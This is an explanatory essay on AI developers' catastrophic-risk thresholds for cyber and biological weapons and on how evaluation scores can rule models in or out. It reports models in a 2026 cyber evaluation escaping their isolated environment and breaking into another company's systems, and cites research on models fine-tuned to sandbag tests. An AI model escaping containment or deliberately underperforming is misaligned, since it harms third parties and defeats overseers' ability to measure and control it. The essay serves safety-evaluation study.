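OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy on severe risks from its models. A model reaches Critical, the framework's top level for cybersecurity, by meeting either of two conditions set out in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

A model meets the exploit condition if it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened (well-protected) critical systems in real use, and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention. An exploit uses a flaw to make software do something it shouldn't. A model meets the whole-attack condition if it can plan new kinds of attack on hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

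The exploit condition covers one stage of a typical attack. An attacker with a working exploit still has to reach the target, move through its network and do something there. The condition is still demanding because the model must succeed on many systems, and finding a flaw and then exploiting it is itself a short chain. The whole-attack condition covers every stage, and the model also has to work out what the stages are.

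Since either condition is enough, a model that writes excellent exploits but cannot navigate any network still counts as Critical. To place a model below Critical, OpenAI needs evidence against both conditions.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which its system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage and deploy them. This definition covers the whole chain, but people carry out the stages, so a model that helps with only one stage could still cross CB-1 if that stage is the one that would otherwise stop them.

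A model crosses the CB-2 threshold, which concerns new weapons, if it can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic asks whether a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes could use the model to complete the work from design to deployment, when it would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The model therefore has to supply only what the team lacks, but the team must be able to complete every stage.

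Anthropic (2026) revised the CB-2 wording in May to match more closely the danger it had in mind. In 2025, the company's upper threshold covered substantial help for moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

OpenAI's biology levels divide in a similar way. A model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices with known threats, and Critical if it can either help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. In the 2025 version that Google applied to Gemini 3 Pro, a model crosses Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. This threshold is not defined in terms of stages or chains.

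| Threshold | Who carries out the chain? | What the model has to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber Critical: exploit condition | Nobody has to complete it | One stage, on many systems |
| OpenAI, cyber Critical: whole-attack condition | The model | Every stage |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic training | Significant help, at any stage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | The scarce expertise the team lacks |
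| OpenAI, biology High | Novices | Meaningful help |
| OpenAI, biology Critical | An expert or the model | Help with a new threat, or every stage |
| Google DeepMind, cyber (2025) | Attackers | Enough help to add severe harm |

None of these texts contains a success rate. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so its policy relies on arguments instead of fixed tests. Developers do set numerical cutoffs for particular tests, but they treat them only as indications.

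### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had concluded this the night before, after a few days of striking results. OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, but it paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security rules and set up monitoring for all of the model's work as an agent.

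On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical level. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards. The evidence came from automated benchmarks, tests led by OpenAI's experts, and tests by an outside security company, Irregular, that included full attack scenarios.

### Single-stage benchmarks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes six automated cyber benchmarks, each testing a single stage of an attack. Four of them show how much the starting point and the scoring rule vary.

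| Benchmark | What the model starts with | What earns credit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with their fixes | Each of 16 signs of progress towards running its own code | Astra 100% |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws, each with proof that it can be triggered | Running its own code through the intended flaw | Astra ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol |
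| SRE-Bench | 262 compiled programs, without their source code | Meeting all six objectives for a program | Astra 99.2%, Sol 68.7%, with four attempts |
| Sandbox Bench | The source code of 22 targets, with flaws that were almost all unknown | Obtaining a protected piece of text | Astra 10 of 22, Sol 1 of 22 |

ExploitBench and ExploitGym work much like supplied checkpoints, because the flaw has already been found and the model has to complete the next stage. SEC-bench Pro, another of the six, tests the finding stage on 183 flaws, but its tasks are different, so evaluators can't multiply its scores by those from ExploitBench or ExploitGym.

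ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress but pools it over five attempts. Suppose two attempts each show eight of the 16 signs, with four in common, and the other three attempts show nothing new. The model then scores 12 out of 16, or 75%, on that flaw, although no attempt got further than 50%. If any attempt runs the model's own code, the model gets full marks for the flaw. Astra's 100% therefore means that at least one attempt succeeded on every flaw, not that every attempt did. Astra achieved this even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

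ExploitGym gives no partial credit and, unlike ExploitBench, requires the exploit to use the intended flaw. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but remembered a different one and succeeded with that. ExploitBench counted this as a full success. The same run would fail on ExploitGym, where a judge model checks which flaw was used. The stricter rule better measures skill with an unfamiliar flaw, but an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

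OpenAI suspected that Astra's perfect ExploitBench score was partly due to memory of old flaws, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. These results are better evidence for the exploit condition than the original score, because the condition is about unknown flaws.

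Sandbox Bench is closer still, because nearly all the flaws in its software were unknown when Astra found them. Astra succeeded on four of five runtimes (programs that run other programs), five of fourteen programs that read files, and one of three that control outgoing network traffic. But in practice, as OpenAI points out, further layers of protection surround software like this, so a success on Sandbox Bench is a success against only the first layer.

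### Tests led by experts

OpenAI's security experts also tested Astra on real, widely used software in a laboratory. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not give the model ideas or direct its research. Astra received a goal, source code and common research tools. It could use the web and divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself.

The targets included a browser and the core of an operating system. Astra found several unknown flaws in the browser and, after 29 hours, combined its findings into an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public release and asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control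 within 12 hours.

These runs covered the full chain, from finding a flaw to using it, so they test the exploit condition far more directly than the benchmarks do. The browser test was not a full measure of unaided work, because Astra continued only after the experts had spotted a problem and given it a new goal. The last 12 hours of that test started from an exploit Astra had built itself, which avoids the usual doubts about supplied checkpoints.

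OpenAI describes these successes in detail but gives no success rate, saying only that its experts ran several such tests. The results show that Astra can do this work on two hardened systems, but not how often it would succeed on others. They also don't cover the rest of an attack, such as choosing an organisation to target and moving through its network.

In its summary of the decision, OpenAI closely follows the exploit condition, saying that Astra can discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI does not say separately whether Astra meets the whole-attack condition, and the framework does not require OpenAI to do so.

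### Irregular's full scenarios

The evidence closest to the whole-attack condition came from Irregular. *CyScenarioBench* describes how the company builds its long scenarios. Irregular studies real incidents and draws each one as an attack tree, a diagram of the routes to an attacker's goal and what each step requires. It then builds a new network with the same structure, including simulated employees and defences that react. The model has to choose a route, keep track of what it has gained, and recover from its mistakes.

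Irregular distinguishes three levels of test. A task tests one skill, a path follows one branch of the tree, and a campaign simulates the full attack with several possible routes. Irregular reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to sequence them. It concludes that tests of single tasks "underestimate operational risk", but the failures it describes would make such tests overestimate what a model can do. Single-task tests would underestimate the risk only if a model can make up for weak skills by planning well, or if a person can do the sequencing.

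In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra's average success rate on ten of these scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra succeeded at least once on nine scenarios, and Sol on six, according to OpenAI's card. If each average covers all ten scenarios equally, Astra was also more reliable on the scenarios it could solve, succeeding about 66% of the time, compared with about 45% for Sol on the ones it could solve.

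Irregular also ran 22 short challenges, each testing a single skill:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks, single skills | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws, single skills | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection, single skills | 51% | 52% |
| Full scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Success on the full scenarios more than doubled, while the largest gain on single skills was 15 percentage points. A compounding-error model predicts this pattern, because a small gain at every stage compounds over a long chain. Better planning could also produce it, and the published averages can't separate the two explanations. Evasion barely improved, yet the scenario score rose to 59%. If every scenario had a necessary stage that Astra passed only 52% of the time, its average could not have exceeded 52% except by chance, so at least some scenarios must have lacked such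 a stage or offered a way around it.

Irregular's third set of tests, FrontierCyber, uses real software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven in the hardest group, Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but its predictions were poor for the lower groups. Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard, and Astra did better on Hard (39%) than on Medium (30%).

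OpenAI's expert-led successes may not conflict with Irregular's failures to breach fully hardened targets. Both of OpenAI's conditions use the word "hardened", but the two companies tested different targets and may have meant different things by the word. OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra many copies of itself and more than a day to work. Astra's successes on AISI's Zero Energy range would also be relevant to the whole-attack condition, but OpenAI's system card did not include them as evidence.

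### Google DeepMind's search for expensive stages

Developers who rely on single-stage tests have to decide which stages to test. For its 2025 cyber evaluation framework, Google DeepMind studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and reduced them to seven typical attack chains. It then looked for the stages that require the most time, skill or money from attackers, and considered where AI could greatly reduce those requirements.

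Suppose that an attack takes a skilled team 100 hours, 80 of them on one stage and 20 on the other four together. An AI that fully automates the four shorter stages saves the team 20 hours. An AI that cuts the time for the longest stage by 90% saves 72 hours, even if it is useless for everything else. The hours for each stage add up, whereas the success probabilities multiply, so a stage can greatly affect the total time even if skilled attackers almost always pass it.

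This approach fits Google's threshold, which concerns the added harm from attackers who use AI. It is less suited to a threshold that requires a model to complete a whole attack, because the stage that takes people the most effort may not be the one where an agent fails, and an agent working alone also has to connect the stages. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, did well on single-stage challenges but failed every challenge with several stages.

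### OpenAI's bottleneck tests in biology

OpenAI uses similar reasoning for its biology levels. It believes practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so it tests for the High level with four sets of questions about troubleshooting experiments. It sets most of the pass marks at the 80th-percentile expert score. Astra exceeded three of the four marks, and OpenAI treated it as High.

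One of the three depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra scored 63% on a set of 60 questions, below the mark of 80%, but many of its answers were refusals. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%, which is an upper bound on what the model knows. This method is reasonable for a developer that wants to avoid missing a dangerous skill, but it would be wrong for estimating an actual success rate.

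For the Critical level, OpenAI tests what it considers a different bottleneck, the design of new biological agents. In its four tests, a model has to predict unpublished laboratory results, such as how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra scored below the marks OpenAI set for all four, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. The marks are provisional, and OpenAI based those for the three new tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The conclusion also depends on whether designing new agents is necessary for everything the Critical level covers.

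### Claude Opus 4 and "cannot rule out"

Anthropic made its best-known threshold decision in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. Its *System Card* (2025) for the model divided evaluations into rule-out and rule-in. Rule-out evaluations show that a model is below a threshold if it misses certain targets. Rule-in evaluations show that it has crossed one, so they have higher pass marks and usually involve trials with people. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out evaluations.

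Two long virology tasks each combined several subtasks in designing a workflow and laboratory protocols, and the model had to complete every subtask accurately to succeed. A score below 50% counted towards ruling out the dangerous-capability threshold, a score above 80% counted towards ruling it in, and a score in between meant that further evaluation was needed.

| | Task 1, best of five attempts | Task 2, at least one success in five |
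|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 83% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 63.5% |

Both scores use the best of several attempts, so they are much higher than a single attempt would give. If the five attempts at the second task are independent and equally likely to succeed, a score of 72% means each succeeds about 22% of the time. On the same assumption, the 80% mark corresponds to about 28% per attempt, and the 50% mark to about 13%. These marks make sense for an attacker who can recognise a good answer among five, but reaching them doesn't mean the model is reliable.

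Some of the scores also combined different versions of a model. Sonnet 4 refused part of the second task, so Anthropic used a version without safety training for that part. For both models, the reported score on this task was the best across several versions. These choices guard against underestimating a capability, but the resulting scores may not describe any one model.

Anthropic also ran an uplift trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on the key steps. People with only the internet averaged 25%, those with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%, which was 2.53 times the internet-only average.

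Anthropic had decided that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that uplift of at least 5 times, or "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would add significant risk. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4 times. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two groups' scores, it could not have exceeded 0.75, and the trial could not have reached either of the upper thresholds.

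The lower mark was equivalent to an average score of 70%, seven points above the Opus 4 group's average. Anthropic reports a margin of 13 points on each group's average, so the result was below the mark, but not clearly. The grades were also a kind of partial-progress score. Every participant, including those in the Opus 4 group, made at least one critical error, so none of the plans would have worked as written.

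Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, which was then almost the same as today's CB-1, but it could not rule this out, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards as a precaution. It ruled out the need for them in Sonnet 4, although that model's scores on both virology tasks were in the middle zone. It based that decision on the other evidence, including expert testing and the uplift trial.

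### The Mythos models

By 2026, Anthropic was treating its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities, and the harder question was whether they crossed CB-2. When it released Claude Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic judged that the model did not, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

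Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two virology tasks, above the old mark of 0.80. In 2025, a score above that mark counted towards ruling a model in. Anthropic now calls such a score "notable" and says the results support treating the model as CB-1.

Mythos 5.1's results on the automated tests for CB-2 did not place it below the threshold either. In one test, models analysed data on unfamiliar RNA sequences and designed new sequences. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile of 57 human participants, many of them among the best in their field. It also passed a test of predicting which variants of a harmless virus shell would assemble. Anthropic regards success on such tests as necessary but not sufficient for CB-2, because the tests cover short, well-defined tasks.

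A tabletop exercise matched the wording of CB-2 more closely. Five biologists with PhDs, each working with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to develop an end-to-end strategy for protecting crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams had specialists in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best team without a specialist outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

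This suggests that a model can replace much specialist knowledge, at least in planning. But the exercise involved only five teams and no laboratory work, and CB-2 describes world-leading specialists rather than ordinary ones.

Expert testing suggested the opposite. Specialists in chemical and biological defence worked through scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights that few experts could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model about as helpful as a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4. The experts did rate the resulting plans as largely feasible from start to finish, but those plans also relied on the experts' own skill.

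The decision rested mainly on weaknesses that the testers described. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, sometimes misreported published findings, and presented guessed numbers with confidence. It was too optimistic about its plans until someone challenged it. Anthropic also found that the model "misses how errors compound across a multi-step program", a failure that no single-stage test would reveal. Users who could recognise the errors usually caught them, while others carried them into later steps.

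These reasons are relevant because CB-2 is about replacing people who would catch such errors. But they come from a few experts' judgment, and the chemists disagreed sharply. The experts also used a version without safety training, which Anthropic suspects showed some of these weaknesses more strongly than the final model. This modestly reduced Anthropic's confidence in the result.

Outside organisations helped with several of the tests. For example, Frontier Design Group worked on the tabletop exercise, and Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA designs. They supplied evidence, but Anthropic made the overall CB-2 judgment. For automated AI research, by contrast, the card cites external testing by METR that was consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion. For OpenAI's Astra, the nonprofit SecureBio ran separate biology tests and found record scores on some of them, but questioned whether the model's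 best answer on one task would work in practice.

The CB-2 judgment had less effect on safeguards than the Opus 4 decision. Anthropic's policy is to respond to CB-2 by extending its protections to a wider range of biological work. But Anthropic had already restricted more dual-use research for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 than for weaker models, without concluding that either had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the models that replaced them in November. The public gets Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

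## What can each score rule in or rule out?

Decisions like those on Astra and the Mythos models draw on many kinds of evidence, but test scores support only a few basic arguments. Evaluators can use a completed full run to argue that a model has crossed a threshold. They can argue that it has not on any of three grounds: every full run failed, the model can't pass a necessary stage, or its calculated success rate is too low.

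The developers' thresholds described above don't include a success rate. Suppose one required a model to complete the five-stage task alone in at least 10% of attempts. The five-stage agent completes 13% of its runs, so it has crossed that threshold, and any argument that it hasn't is mistaken.

### One full success

Completing the chain rules a model in if the test was at least as hard as the situation that the threshold describes and nobody did part of the work for the model. Evaluators don't have to show that they gave the model its best chance, because a better setup could only have raised its score. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) quotes Barnett and Thiergart's claim that evaluations "can establish lower bounds on AI capabilities" but not upper ones.

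Evaluators have to show that a success was real. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a procedure reports a false success with probability ε, a reproduced success raises the odds that the model is capable by a factor of 1/ε. With a false-success rate of 1%, the odds rise a hundredfold. A single success among many runs is weaker evidence. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed runs, an agent with no ability will appear to succeed at least once in about 10% of ten-run tests. To check a success, evaluators can try to reproduce it or read the record of the run to see whether the model cheated.

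Leaked help is harder to notice. If a configuration mistake made stage three as easy as the other stages, the five-stage agent would finish 59% of its runs. Those successes would be good evidence about the other four stages but no evidence about the third.

One success also shows only that the model can do the task, not how often. One success in ten runs gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 0.5%, far below the hypothetical threshold of 10%. Evaluators would need about 250 full runs for even a 50% chance of showing that the agent's true rate of 13% is above 10%. The argument is therefore much stronger when the threshold concerns whether a model can do the task at all than when it concerns reliability.

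Models sometimes succeed outside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the models exploited an unknown flaw, gained extra permissions and moved between systems. The incident rules out the objection that the target was unrealistic. But one incident doesn't show how often the models would succeed, or whether they could break into better-protected targets.

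### No full success

To rule a model out as dangerous because every full run failed, evaluators have to show that a dangerous model would probably have succeeded at least once under the same conditions, and that a real attacker would have no important help that the agent lacked.

Ten runs are too few to show that an agent's success rate is below the 10% threshold, because ten failures are compatible with a rate of up to 26%. After 29 straight failures the upper bound drops below 10%, and the five-stage agent would fail that many in a row only about 2% of the time. Evaluators can usually do enough runs for a threshold this high.

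Rarer successes are much harder to rule out. Kaur compares pairs of hypotheses in which the dangerous model produces harmful output twice as often as the acceptable one. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a test of 520 prompts with no harmful output reduces the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

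Repeating a test doesn't help if the setup limits the model's performance. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists the standard premises of an inability argument, an argument that a model is too weak to cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards. One is that the model still fails after developers have fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the test tasks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, sets similar standards. Developers who sign it agree to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, allow enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and look for software bugs and refusals that lower the scores. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

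A model might also fail on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* cites work by van der Weij and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to imitate the scores of a weaker model. Repeating the test on such a model would produce the same misleading scores.

The premise about outside help is most likely to fail when one stage is a bottleneck for the agent. If the five-stage agent passed stage three only once in a thousand tries, it would finish about 0.07% of its runs and score zero in almost any test of practical size. If a person did stage three, the agent would finish 66% of its runs.

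According to CSIS, states, criminal groups and novices start with different resources, and AI may supply some of what each lacks. A string of zeros therefore means little until evaluators specify who would use the model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that companies often don't specify in their thresholds whether they assume a novice or an expert.

### A required stage near zero

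Evaluators have a stronger case for ruling a model out if it almost never passes a stage that every route to the goal must include. To test this, they start the model from a supplied checkpoint at least as good as any state it would reach alone, and give it its best chance of passing. If the model still fails, and nobody else can do the stage for it, it can't complete the chain.

An agent cannot complete a chain more often than it passes any necessary stage, even when success at different stages has a shared cause.

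A stage test can also be more informative than a full run. In Kaur's example, a procedure succeeds with 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failure reduces the odds of danger by a factor of nine, and two independent failures by a factor of 81. A dangerous model may fail most full runs of a long chain, so one failed full run provides much less information.

For the same reason, a test used to rule a model out should be *easier* than the real task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, gives the example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting. A hypothetical developer says in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence against expert-level skill. A higher score would be only minor evidence for it, because answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier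 than helping in a laboratory.

If the agent fails stage three in all 300 independent trials from a checkpoint, the upper bound on its success rate is about 1% for that stage and therefore for the whole chain. 300 full runs could give the same bound, but they would include about 810 stage attempts. The checkpoint bound also holds for a later version that is perfect at the other four stages, as long as it is no better at stage three.

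The real five-stage agent passes stage three 20% of the time, so evaluators can't rule out an end-to-end success rate as high as 20% from this alone.

The hardest premise to establish is that the agent can't avoid the stage. If stage three has a second route that the agent passes half the time, the agent will finish 33% of its runs even if it never succeeds on the first route. *Safety Cases* therefore requires testers to be about as good at finding routes as real users and the AI itself. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that some attack methods are secret for national security reasons, so developers may need help from governments to find them.

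Whether anyone else could do the stage depends on the attacker. CSIS notes that a model might explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges. That stops an ordinary person, but not a state that already has centrifuges. Goemans and colleagues deal with this by specifying an attacker, a type of attack and a target for each risk. They recommend testing the easiest dangerous scenarios first, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

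### A product or a fitted error rate below the threshold

Multiplying the stage scores or applying a compounding-error model gives an estimate of end-to-end success, not an upper limit, so evaluators can't rule out the model being tested just because the result is below the threshold.

Random error alone can make the estimate too low. If evaluators run ten trials per stage on the five-stage agent, it has a 38% chance of passing stage three at most once. The checkpoint product will then be at most 10%, and usually well below that. Evaluators can correct for this by using the upper end of a confidence interval, but the interval doesn't account for mistakes in the method.

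One such mistake is to assume that successes at different stages are independent. With the same five stage scores, an agent's end-to-end success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, depending on how much its successes at different stages fall on the same targets. The earlier agent passes all five stages on the same fifth of its targets, so even if we multiplied the checkpoint product by ten as a safety margin, the result would be far below the true success rate. Recovery from errors and unplanned routes can also raise success above the product, as they did in tests of the milestone method.

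A fitted error rate has the same weakness. In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, it predicted 13% success at four hours when the true rate was 33%, so evaluators with a 20% threshold would wrongly rule the agent out.

### A simulation of dangerous-capability testing

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how well a set of tests keeps up with increasingly dangerous AI. They arrange the tests on a single scale of danger. A model's true level is y, and the estimate ŷ is the highest level that any test detects. Tests above the true level always fail, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. The bias is the average estimate minus the true level:

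bias = E[ŷ] − y

This is a negative number, although the paper calls it positive, and its size shows how much the tests underestimate the danger.

The detection rate, k, measures how thoroughly the tests cover each part of the scale. If k is constant, the chance of detecting that a model has crossed a threshold at y* is

1 − e^(−k(y − y*))

The chance is zero at the threshold and grows as the model moves past it. With steady testing, the underestimate settles at about 1/k levels.

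Bova and colleagues compared a strong and a weak set of tests on a danger scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. Their results correspond to a detection rate of 2 for the strong set and 0.5 for the weak set, so the strong set underestimates danger by about half a level and the weak set by about two levels. At level 10, there is still a chance of just under 10% that the weak set has not detected that the threshold was crossed.

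The results are much worse if testing is sparser at higher levels. When the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, the weak set misses the crossing 40% of the time and the strong set about 10%. If the threshold is far enough into the sparsely tested range, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

Full runs that nearly always return zero are like the thinly tested range. Suppose evaluators think a model is equally likely to be below the threshold or two levels past it. If the detection rate is 0.1, finding nothing lowers the probability that the model is past the threshold only from 50% to 45%. At a detection rate of 2, the same result would lower it to about 2%.

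Bova and colleagues also simulated a set of tests concentrated on the most severe dangers. These tests badly underestimated danger until models reached that level, which can leave developers unprepared. The researchers recommend dividing a limited testing budget between severe dangers and the level that current models have reached. For a chained task, this probably means testing single stages as well as the whole chain.

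The percentages are illustrative because the model isn't fitted to real evaluations. It also assumes that there are no false alarms and that tests fail independently. In practice, one faulty harness could make every test miss the same capability. Bova and colleagues leave it to future work to estimate what an AI model can't do.

### The costs of the two errors

How much evidence is enough depends on the cost of each mistake. Let M be the cost of leaving a dangerous model without extra safeguards and R the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when

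probability that the model has crossed the threshold > R / (R + M)

If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as restricting a model needlessly, developers should restrict the model whenever the probability that it is dangerous is above 1/21, or about 5%.

Suppose a model either succeeds in 10% of runs or can't do the task, and evaluators initially give each possibility a 50% probability. Ten failures lower the probability that the model can do the task to 26%, and 29 failures lower it to 4.5%, just enough to justify not restricting the model. If failing to restrict a capable model were 1,000 times as bad as restricting an incapable one, they would need 66 failures. But if there is a 10% chance that a flaw in the setup would make even a capable model fail every run, the probability can't fall below 9%. Evaluators would then have to improve the setup instead of adding runs.

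Needless restriction can reduce safety. CSIS argues that defenders need to get models with strong cyber skills before attackers do. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters. If the attacker loses little by failing and attempts are independent, a 1% success rate gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate would have to be about 0.05% or lower, and evaluators would need around 5,800 full runs in a row without a success to show this.

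### When stage scores warn early, and when they warn too early

Safeguards take time to build, so developers benefit from a warning before a model crosses a threshold. The table shows how an agent might improve if it were equally good at all five stages.

| Pass rate at each stage | End-to-end success | Chance of any success in ten full runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 50% | 3% | 27% |
| 70% | 17% | 84% |
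| 90% | 59% | Almost 100% |

If the agent improves from 30% to 50% per stage, stage tests will probably detect the change, but ten full runs will usually still produce no successes. The agent reaches the 10% threshold for full-run success when it passes each stage about 63% of the time. An alert set at an average stage score of 50% would trigger earlier.

The same alert would probably come too early for an agent that passes the third of five stages 1% of the time and each of the others 90% of the time. Its average stage score is 72%, but it finishes only about one run in 150. Developers could restrict it for a capability it doesn't have while it remains stuck at stage three through several releases.

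People who favour early action reply that someone else might do the missing stage, or that the next version of the model might suddenly learn it. Those who are more sceptical can point to evidence from biology. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, but in the laboratory trial described earlier, people with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than people without it.

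In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results weren't a strong argument that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies could provide better evidence, but stronger models were available by the time they finished, which is a good reason not to wait for proof. However, Anthropic also said that its uncertainty had weakened its case for action by other companies and governments, which is a drawback of acting on ambiguous scores.

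Part of the disagreement disappears if an alert triggers closer examination instead of immediate restrictions. A false alarm then leads only to some extra testing, so developers can reasonably set the alert threshold low.

### Alert levels and safety margins

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds meant to flag when a model might reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and then prepares a response plan, usually with stronger safeguards. The April 2026 version also added lower "tracked" levels for some significant but less severe risks.

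The EU code requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for later improvements in capability, tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that might not work. Developers must also act if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, and they must estimate when their models will reach the next risk level. The code requires these levels to be measurable but doesn't set the margin's size.

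On a chained task, an alert may need a very large margin. Suppose an agent passes each of five stages 26% of the time and so completes 0.12% of its runs. If the next version halves the failure rate at every stage, it will pass each stage 63% of the time and complete 10% of its runs. To get a warning one version ahead, developers would have to set the alert at a completion rate of 0.12%, which is about one success in 800 full runs. They could measure a 26% pass rate at each stage with far fewer trials. Stage scores can therefore be useful for an alert even when their product is not a safe upper limit on the completion rate.

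Goemans and colleagues also recommend conservative thresholds, because attackers may have better data or techniques than the evaluators. These thresholds cause more false alarms, and developers may respond by raising the alert threshold. Google's framework allows this if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable if the alarm was false, but repeated increases could eliminate the margin between the alert threshold and the critical level. Developers could reduce this danger by stating before the test which results would justify a change.

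The EU code also lets developers skip some evaluations for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, within a small margin of error, and there must be no other sign of materially higher risk. This avoids the need for an upper limit, but agents with the same benchmark average can finish different shares of their runs. An agent that passes every stage 76% of the time has the same average as the five-stage agent but finishes 25% of its runs instead of 13%. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* also warns that if each new model only has to add little risk to the last, developers may gradually come to accept a level of danger they would have rejected at the start.
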